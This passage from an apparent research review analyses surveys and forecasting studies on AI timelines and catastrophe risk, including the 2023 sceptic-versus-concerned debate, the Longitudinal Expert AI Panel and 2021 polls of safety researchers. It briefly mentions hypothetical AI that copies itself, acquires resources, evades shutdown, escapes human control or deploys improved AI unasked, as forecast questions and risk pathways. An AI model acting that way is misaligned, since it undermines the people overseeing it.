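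The institute also found that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This weakens the argument that the lower estimates deserve more trust because the people who gave them were better at predicting other people's forecasts, but it doesn't support the higher estimates either. The check could have missed a weak correlation, because chance can produce correlations of up to 0.15 even with all 169 participants, and 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. Few of those questions were about AI, so someone with an unusually good understanding of AI could still have an average score.

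More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports newer dates from both kinds of forecasters, but these can't replace a comparison within the tournament. Since the tournament's participants gave both AGI probabilities and risk estimates before the recent progress, an analyst could test in 2030 whether those who were right about the speed of AI had also been more worried.

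## A structured debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk

Participants in the 2022 tournament blamed slow written threads and anonymous teams for their failure to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, paying 22 people by the hour and using video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides again changed their views very little. Both sides gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive this century, so the study helps isolate the other reasons they disagree about the danger.

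### Who debated, and how

The organisers recruited participants because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

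Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and wrote out reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for questions that might settle the dispute. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

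The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying more attention. Only one cited something like an argument, which was based on how other species fared after humans arose.

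Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result, because at the end each side listed the best arguments for both positions and the lists mostly matched. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned position, they left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that human survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite claim, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Both sides multiply a chain of probabilities and get a small number, but the sceptics do this for extinction and the concerned group for survival.

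### Where the forecasts agree and differ

Participants also forecast when AI would become powerful and how much harm it would do over the next thousand years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. "Severe harm" in the table covers extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

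| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
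| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability that powerful AI arrives this century gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics' before the division and is about 170 times theirs afterwards, so disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explains none of the gap.

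Whether powerful AI arrives early or late this century could still matter, but the study has no forecast for a deadline before the century's end. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different if the question concerned the 22nd century or later, because building such a system, its becoming misaligned and its killing everyone would each take time.

The sceptics' median forecasts put at least 350 years between powerful AI and the time when AI has as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics thought that time would never come. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, and thought AI would be slow to master physical work. They also saw a substantial chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely. Several concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and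 soon far exceed human experts. The two groups therefore disagree about takeoff speed, but the date when AI gains that much power over humans is an imperfect measure of it, because it also depends on whether people hand over power.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about harm over a thousand years, and the two groups' totals were close. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within that time. One of the 11 sceptics commented on Astral Codex Ten that the group found even a risk of 0.1% to 1% frighteningly high.

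But the similarity of the totals is easy to overstate. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance that no severe harm would occur, which is higher than the answers of at least three quarters of the concerned group. The totals also include outcomes far milder than extinction, so they don't show that the groups agree about extinction in the long run. Timing differs too. Adding up the medians for the three periods, the concerned group placed about 90% of its probability of severe harm before 2100 and the sceptics about 19%. (The sceptics' three figures add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians need not sum.)

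Among outcomes before 2100, the groups disagreed most about AI intentionally causing human extinction. The concerned group's median probability was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold difference. The sceptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that misuse would make life much worse without killing everyone (4% against 2%). So the dispute is mostly about whether AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill people, which is close to the question of how difficult alignment is.

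### The search for questions that would change minds

If the groups disagreed only about when AI will arrive, the dispute would be simple to end. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They differ only on how likely that growth is, so they would agree almost completely once they learned whether it had happened.

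The organisers and participants looked for real questions of this kind. They collected about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four. For every question, a participant gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers calculated the risk if the answer was no, since the two conditional risks, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the person's overall estimate:

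P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

Suppose a person sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 35% chance that the answer to a question will be yes, and a 28% chance of catastrophe if it is yes. Their chance of catastrophe if the answer is no must then be 15.7%. The organisers scored each question by how much its answer would reduce the person's uncertainty about catastrophe on average, as a share of the reduction from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The scores match a calculation using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The question in this example scores about 2.1%.

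For each side, the best question that will have an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table gives the medians for each group, which started at about 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| | Sceptics' best question | Concerned group's best question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates |
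| Chance of a yes | 5% | 20% |
| Risk after a yes | 1% | 6% |
| Risk after a no | 0.02% | 32% |
| Score | 1.15% | 2.43% |

Neither group put much weight on the other's authorities. The question about alignment researchers scored zero for the median sceptic, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates. If people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, participants would probably take it as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than simply copy them.

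Because a question can matter to one person without bringing two people closer together, the organisers also measured how far each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, for all 121 possible pairs. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair, one person at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by 5.35%. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converted the result to points. Averaging the pair's gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%.

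Most of that small convergence would come from a no answer. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25% and would lower their risk estimate to about 23% after a no. The median sceptic would raise theirs tenfold, to 1%, after a yes, but put the chance of a yes at only 1%.

No question did much better, which is unsurprising because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. The organisers may also have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together.

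Many questions about near-term capabilities had little value. Questions about whether AI would write well-placed academic articles and popular apps by 2030, or push average American growth to 4%, scored zero for the median person on both sides. The sceptics did not simply expect less from AI over the next few years, as they gave higher probabilities than the concerned group on questions about AI coding (70% against 65%) and AI solving new mathematical problems (20% against 10%).

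### Would faster progress close the gap?

The conditional forecasts give more direct evidence about pace than the headline medians, because participants said how worried they would be if rapid change occurred. The last column shows the concerned group's median divided by the sceptics' median.

| Catastrophe by 2100, if this happens | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition (initial forecast) | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
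| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked, by 2030 | 0.21% | 30% | 143 |
| AI needs 100 times less computing for top results within one month, by 2030 | 0.30% | 32% | 107 |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 0.50% | 26% | 52 |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities, by 2030 | 1.00% | 25% | 25 |
| AI kills large, increasing numbers of people in two incidents, by 2030 | 1.30% | 17% | 13 |

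Signs of a very fast takeoff would leave the concerned group at least 50 times as worried as the sceptics. The ratio falls further if AI systems show dangerous abilities or kill people, which fits the sceptics' stated preference for demonstrations over theory. These answers are rough, since the concerned group's median on the question about deadly incidents was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour.

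The participants also disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 would raise their risk estimate if it happened, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Six of the 11 concerned participants would lower it, and some argued that people could get so much economic value only from AI they had learned to control. Others on both sides thought such growth would be a sign of more dangerous systems or a less stable society. So even people concerned about AI risk can expect rapid change without expecting catastrophe.

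One concerned participant described how a slow takeoff could lower the risk. On this view, smooth progress would leave the first misaligned superintelligence with only a small lead over many other systems, some of which would have reasons to stop it. The study has no conditional forecast that isolates the effect of takeoff speed on risk.

### What selecting people by risk does to the results

The organisers picked people by their risk estimates, so the large gap between the two groups' estimates existed from the start. The sample also left out most people with estimates in between. For example, an estimate of 5%, the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, would have been too high for the sceptics and too low for the concerned group.

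The study shows that some people expect powerful AI this century and put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. It can't show how common that combination is, because the organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people for their views on risk. The participants aren't typical of people with their risk estimates either, since the organisers also wanted good communicators. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group came from that pool, so differences in training may explain some of the apparent link between beliefs.

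Selecting participants from two opposing groups also inflates correlations. For explosive growth by 2070, the sceptics' answers ranged from 0.1% to 11.2% and the concerned group's from 15% to 75%. For existential catastrophe, their initial answers ranged from almost zero to 3% and from 4% to 65%. The groups' ranges don't overlap on either question, so the sceptics gave the 11 lowest answers to both. This guarantees a rank correlation between growth and catastrophe of about 0.5 or higher, even if the people within each group who expected growth most were the least worried. If the two answers were unrelated within each group, the correlation across all 22 participants would still be about 0.75.

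An analyst would learn more by looking at correlations within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code, contains each participant's risk estimates and conditional forecasts under an alias. But with 11 people in a group, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.6 in either direction, so only a very strong link would be detectable.

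## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

After the 2023 debate, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited several hundred people for their standing in their fields. Since June 2025 it has sent them a new survey about once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Because the same people answer each time, an analyst could test whether those who expect AI to advance quickly also expect more danger, even if the two questions come months apart.

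### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's recruitment and first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They approached highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one survey, 119 work in AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. For comparison, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had taken an active part in the institute's earlier studies.

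The panellists put in more effort than most survey respondents. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of participation, and the institute pays prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons.

The team listed about 4,000 people it hoped to recruit, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. The other experts presumably came through colleagues' recommendations. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues report that weighting the answers to correct for these differences changes the results little, but they checked this only for forecasts of progress and adoption. Catastrophe estimates may depend more on how many effective altruists joined.

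### A question about other people's votes

In the first survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. Panellists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

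The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the paper presented these numbers as the chance of each scenario. In November 2025, a reader objected that the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone who expected 30% to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

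An expert's forecast of the share of the panel that will choose a scenario can differ from the probability she gives that scenario, depending on how she arrives at her answer. Suppose she sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Her average forecast is 25.5%, close to her probability, but the most likely result is 4%, and she could reasonably give either number. Her answer also depends on how she expects her colleagues to judge progress, so an expert who expects rapid progress but thinks the others will be slow to admit it would look like a sceptic.

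The public gave the rapid-progress scenario an average probability of 26%, slightly more than the experts did, but expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. People who have little idea may split their probability evenly among the three scenarios, which would give the rapid one 33%. These answers are therefore a weak measure of how fast someone expects AI to advance.

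### AGI dates in spring 2026

The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a more direct question about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The answers also depend on colleagues' opinions, but they are probabilities.

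Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't, so they are earlier than the timelines in most other surveys. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their 50% date at around 2057.

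Panellists also forecast a narrower milestone, the year when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The groups differed far less about the end of 2026, when they expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively at the same success rate. The public's later date therefore mostly reflects slower expected progress after 2026.

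Superforecasters had been slightly more cautious than experts the year before. In the first three surveys, they predicted less progress than experts in 26% of comparable forecasts and more in 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the two groups' forecasts as similar in the fourth survey. Between the first and eighth surveys, superforecasters who answered both raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, while the experts went from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' larger increase would make sense if they had underestimated progress more than experts, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they did over the previous 18 months.

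### Catastrophe estimates a few weeks later

The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Bloomberg cited the results in September, and the Greek news site Insider.gr relayed its article, giving the medians for experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) confirms the experts' figures.

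The same survey covered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports those answers. The table shows each group's risk estimates beside its forecasts of progress. A dash marks a figure these publications don't give.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
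|---|---|---|---|
| Panel majority agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | – |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | – |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | – |
| Smaller harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters expect the software milestone earliest and give the highest probability of the smaller harmful event, while the public expects the milestone latest and gives the lowest probability. Superforecasters also expect AGI and eight-hour software tasks slightly earlier than experts do, but their estimates of catastrophe are less than half as high.

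The two events would probably have different causes. Forecasters most often expected the smaller one to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which require only widespread use of AI. For the catastrophe, participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and AI that escapes human control. One less worried participant thought deaths on that scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI at most in a supporting role. Experts considered a catastrophe by 2050 about one thirtieth as likely as the smaller event, while superforecasters considered it about one eightieth as likely. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how bad AI disasters could become.

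### How the order has changed since 2022

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected AGI earlier than superforecasters did and gave higher catastrophe estimates. The next table shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' for each year. The 2026 figure for AGI is an upper limit, because superforecasters give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, and experts give it the same chance by 2050.

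| Forecast | Ratio in 2022 | Ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 2.2 | 1.0 or less |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 35 | 3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

The gap in timelines between experts and superforecasters has closed, but experts still consider catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely. Both groups put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so dividing their catastrophe forecasts by that figure leaves the ratio unchanged. The resulting risk, conditional on AGI, is roughly 6.3% for experts and 3% for superforecasters.

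The gap between superforecasters and experts on catastrophe risk narrowed mostly because the experts lowered their risk estimates, which the change in their timelines can't explain. The timeline gap also narrowed, but mostly because superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, from 20.5% to at least 40%. Their estimate of catastrophe by then rose only from 0.73% to 0.88%. The experts' probability of AGI by 2050 went from 46% to 40%, while their estimate of catastrophe fell from 5% to 2%.

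The most likely reason is that the two groups are made up of different experts. The 2026 panel is far larger than the tournament's small group of AI specialists, and it includes economists and policy researchers. Forecasts of progress in 2025 differed significantly between the panel's four professions in 7.8% of comparisons, when chance would produce about 5%. The professions therefore made similar forecasts of progress, but this doesn't show that they agree about catastrophe.

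Views about risk may also have affected recruitment to the tournament and the panel differently. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, while people with ties to the movement make up 12% of the panel after weighting, even though Murphy and colleagues define such ties broadly. The panel's experts were also less pessimistic in general, which a change of mind about AI alone wouldn't explain. Their median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10%, half the tournament experts' median.

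Both studies defined a catastrophe in essentially the same way, but they judge the arrival of AGI differently. The tournament relied on Nick Bostrom to decide, while the panel uses a demanding definition and relies on a majority of its members. The AGI dates are therefore not strictly comparable across the two studies, although experts and superforecasters answered the same question within each one.

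The three-year difference in 2026 is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert's middle 50% of dates ran from 2039 to 2065. It is safer to say that superforecasters expect AGI no later than experts do than to say they expect it sooner. The AGI and catastrophe forecasts also come from separate surveys, and some panellists may have completed only one.

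### How much faster progress would add to the risk

In the ninth survey, panellists also estimated the risk under the slow and rapid scenarios. Because they assumed a scenario for each estimate, the difference between a probability and a share of votes doesn't affect their answers.

| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
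| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk is 12.5 times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2030, and five times higher for the later deadlines. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity.

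Most panellists probably think rapid AI progress would make the world more dangerous. Their median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10% when they made no assumption about progress and 15% under rapid progress. That five-point rise matches the rise in their estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI, from 5% to 10%. The AI estimate could have risen without any change in the total if panellists had expected people to blame AI for a war or pandemic that would have happened anyway. Some panellists did argue that AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

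Expectations about the pace of progress can't account for the gap between experts and superforecasters. With no assumption about progress, superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%, below the 1% that experts gave for a world of slow progress. If superforecasters shared the experts' view of the danger in each scenario, their estimate would be higher than 0.88% even if they were certain that progress would be slow. Insider.gr reports that superforecasters' estimates, like the experts', roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. Superforecasters seem to agree with experts that faster progress adds danger, but they start from a lower estimate of the risk.

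The experts' disagreement about pace probably explains little of their disagreement about risk. In the first survey, the middle half of experts expected between 10% and 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Suppose these were probabilities, and every expert accepted the median conditional risks for 2100 and gave all remaining probability to slow progress. An expert at 10% would then put the risk at 2.8%, and one at 30% would put it at 4.4%, 1.6 times as high. By comparison, the middle half of extinction estimates in the 2024 AI Impacts survey ran from 1% to 25%.

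The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked language models similar questions. On 10 September 2026, four leading models gave a median forecast of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the panel experts' figure. The models also forecast the highest score any AI would have on an index of AI capabilities six months later. When each assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. Faster progress raises the forecast risk here too, but these models learned from human writing about AI, so their forecasts are poor independent evidence that the link is real.

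### Correlations that nobody has published

Neither Murphy and colleagues nor the institute's posts on the 2026 surveys report how individuals' AGI dates, scenario answers and catastrophe estimates correlate. The scenario estimates cannot show this, because they describe how one person's risk estimate depends on an assumption. For example, two experts could both think rapid progress would make catastrophe five times as likely. The first sees a 60% chance of rapid progress and puts the risk at 0.1% if progress is slow and 0.5% if it is rapid. The second sees a 10% chance of rapid progress but puts the risks at 4% and 20%. Their overall estimates are 0.34% and 5.6%, so the expert who expects slower progress gives a much higher estimate of the risk.

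The panel is large enough to look for a correlation between AGI forecasts and risk forecasts. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys. If about 250 people completed both the eighth and ninth, a correlation stronger than 0.12 would be unlikely to arise by chance. An analyst would have to combine each person's probability of AGI with their dates, because the dates assume that AGI arrives. One person might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century, with a median year of 2040 if it does, and another a 95% chance, with a median year of 2055. The first has the earlier median year, but gives AGI at most a 20% chance of arriving by 2055, while the second gives it 47.5%.

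Some critics doubt that the catastrophe estimates are reliable enough to correlate with other forecasts. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who advises the panel and co-wrote its paper, considers the panel extremely valuable. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and his co-author argue that forecasts of existential risk don't come from any validated method and may be little more than guesses. The catastrophe in the panel's survey is less severe than extinction but just as unprecedented, and forecasters have no record of success with such events. If the objection is right, noise in the estimates would hide part of any real correlation with timelines. A tendency to give high or low numbers on both questions could also create a false correlation.

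The institute has already calculated a measure that would help with that second problem. It divided each respondent's estimate of AI catastrophe by their estimate of catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. People who give high numbers to every kind of disaster don't stand out on this measure, so a correlation between AI's share of the risk and the probability of AGI by 2050 would be harder to attribute to temperament.

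## Polls of AI safety researchers and rationalist communities

There is little evidence on how forecasts of AI arrival and catastrophe correlate among AI safety researchers and the online communities around them, although these groups have argued about both for longer than almost anyone. Two surveys of safety researchers from 2021 concentrate on risk, and one of them left out dates. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where members often discuss AI, has asked its members for both a date and a probability of catastrophe, but nobody seems to have published the correlation.

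### Two questions for 117 people

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed it on to their colleagues. Forty-four people (38%) replied within 23 days.

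Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", one because of too little technical safety research and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for misaligned systems, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

Bensinger didn't ask when AGI would arrive or how fast takeoff would be. One respondent, who put the risk at about 2% on both questions, volunteered that this was not because they doubted AGI would be achieved. They thought it had about a 94% chance of being achieved, but they gave no date.

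Answers differed widely between organisations. The table shows the probability of a drastically worse future because of misaligned systems.

| Affiliation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an organisation other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |

MIRI's staff only partly explain the high average. Without the five respondents who named MIRI as their affiliation, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%, though some who gave no affiliation may also have worked there. Differences between organisations still matter for later studies of dates and risk in this field, because if the staff of one organisation expect both early AGI and disaster, a correlation across the whole field may mostly reflect where people work. Those staff may have chosen colleagues who already agreed with them, or picked up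 both beliefs on the job.

Bensinger published the anonymised answers without analysing them. His write-up quotes comments from 19 respondents next to their two probabilities, which have a correlation of 0.72 on the raw values and 0.79 on ranks. The commenters are not a typical sample. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to leave substantive comments.

The two measures of the same worry correlate fairly strongly, but one person's answers can differ widely. One respondent answered 20% and 90% because they saw technical research as necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, explained that whoever builds advanced AI might ignore or botch a solution to alignment, that competition might put careful developers at a disadvantage, or that no solution might exist. An analyst could therefore find different correlations between arrival dates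 and "risk" in this group depending on which question they used.

The wording could even reverse the link for some people. One respondent gave 50%, partly on the grounds that a future without advanced AI might also be drastically worse than it could have been, but gave about 15% on a narrower reading. Under the broad reading, someone could give a high "risk" because they doubt that AGI will ever arrive.

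### Lower estimates from a similar group

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a second survey of the field in 2021, with 75 respondents. They tried to limit it to people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. They approached MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the same two university institutes, and added independent researchers and smaller groups such as AI Impacts. Respondents gave a mean probability of 23%, and a median of 10%, that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe. For the next 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

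Those two pairs of numbers imply that about half of the risk falls within 50 years, which gives a rough timeline. A person who answered 10% for all time and 9% for the next 50 years must expect dangerous AI within a few decades, while one who answered 10% and 2% expects either late arrival or a long delay between arrival and disaster. The share of risk within 50 years therefore depends on both timelines and something like takeoff speed. Correlating this share with total risk would also be awkward, because total risk is its denominator.

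The organisers mainly wanted to know what respondents thought would have gone wrong if AI did cause a catastrophe. Such answers could show whether people who expect a sudden AI takeover also see more danger overall, but the result depends on whether the analyst uses the probability of a takeover or its share of the total risk. Suppose one researcher puts total risk at 4% and attributes half of it to a sudden takeover, while another puts it at 40% and attributes a fifth of it to a takeover. The second gives a takeover a higher probability, 8% against 2%, but a smaller share of the risk. Correlating total risk with the probability of a takeover builds in a positive link, because a takeover is part of the total. The share is the better measure of how someone thinks AI would go wrong.

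Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition of existential catastrophe covered any that AI caused or made possible, as well as a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential. A reader objected that this lumps together using too much AI and using too little. One of the organisers defended the choice on the grounds that better decisions about AI could have avoided either outcome, but agreed that the instructions should have been clearer. The objection is serious for correlations because a respondent who expects governments to block AGI for centuries could count that as an AI catastrophe, and so report both a very late arrival date and a high risk.

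Their definition covers more ways for things to go wrong than Bensinger's question about misaligned systems, so it should have produced higher estimates. Instead the mean was 23% against 40%, and the median 10% against 30%. Bensinger and the other survey's organisers discussed several possible reasons:

- Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the second survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's.
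- The second survey offered a list of possible answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers look more normal. His own respondents typed a number.
- Bensinger's survey was much shorter, so it may have attracted busier or less interested people.
- Some of his respondents had read an online argument in which he defended high estimates, and may have anchored on it or wanted to please him.

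None of these seems big enough alone to explain the difference. Even respondents to Bensinger's survey who named an employer other than MIRI gave a mean of 28%. The medians of two polls of overlapping groups, taken in roughly the same period, can evidently differ by a factor of three, which is larger than many of the gaps between groups that people cite as evidence about AI risk.

### Numbers that depend on the listener

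Some survey respondents admit that they adjust their probabilities to the audience. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, a researcher who had answered an earlier survey of the field described giving "uncharacteristically low" probabilities for transformative AI within ten years in two conversations with people who might find short timelines off-putting. The researcher hadn't done this on purpose and realised it only afterwards.

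The same researcher felt uneasy answering that earlier survey because they worried it would make them or the community look strange. They assigned 65% to claims they expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real numbers anyway, believing the survey was anonymous.

Bensinger thought that such shading could explain why most public estimates were lower than the answers to his survey. He argued that people who call a risk small but worth worrying about sound like careful scientists, while those who call it large sound like cranks. Pessimists might also fear starting a panic, or a race to build AI first. Another commenter, who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, found this only partly convincing. If anonymity led people to give higher estimates, earlier anonymous surveys should have had high averages too, but three of them had lower averages than Bensinger's.

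If some respondents shade their answers to seem less eccentric, this could create a correlation where none exists. Two researchers might both think that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and that the risk of catastrophe is 40%. One reports those numbers, while the other, worried about seeming eccentric, reports 25% and 10%. Across many such pairs, people who state early dates would also state high risks, although everyone believed the same thing. Anonymous surveys should suffer less from this than interviews or public statements, but anonymity doesn't remove the problem if respondents want the poll to make their community look reasonable.

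Another commenter was surprised by how far apart Bensinger's respondents were, and suggested asking people for both the estimate their own reasoning supports and the estimate they hold after considering other people's views. The commenter expected the second set of estimates to be closer together. If people defer to others about dates but not about risk, or vice versa, correlating their date and risk estimates would mean comparing a group opinion with a personal one.

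### Community surveys

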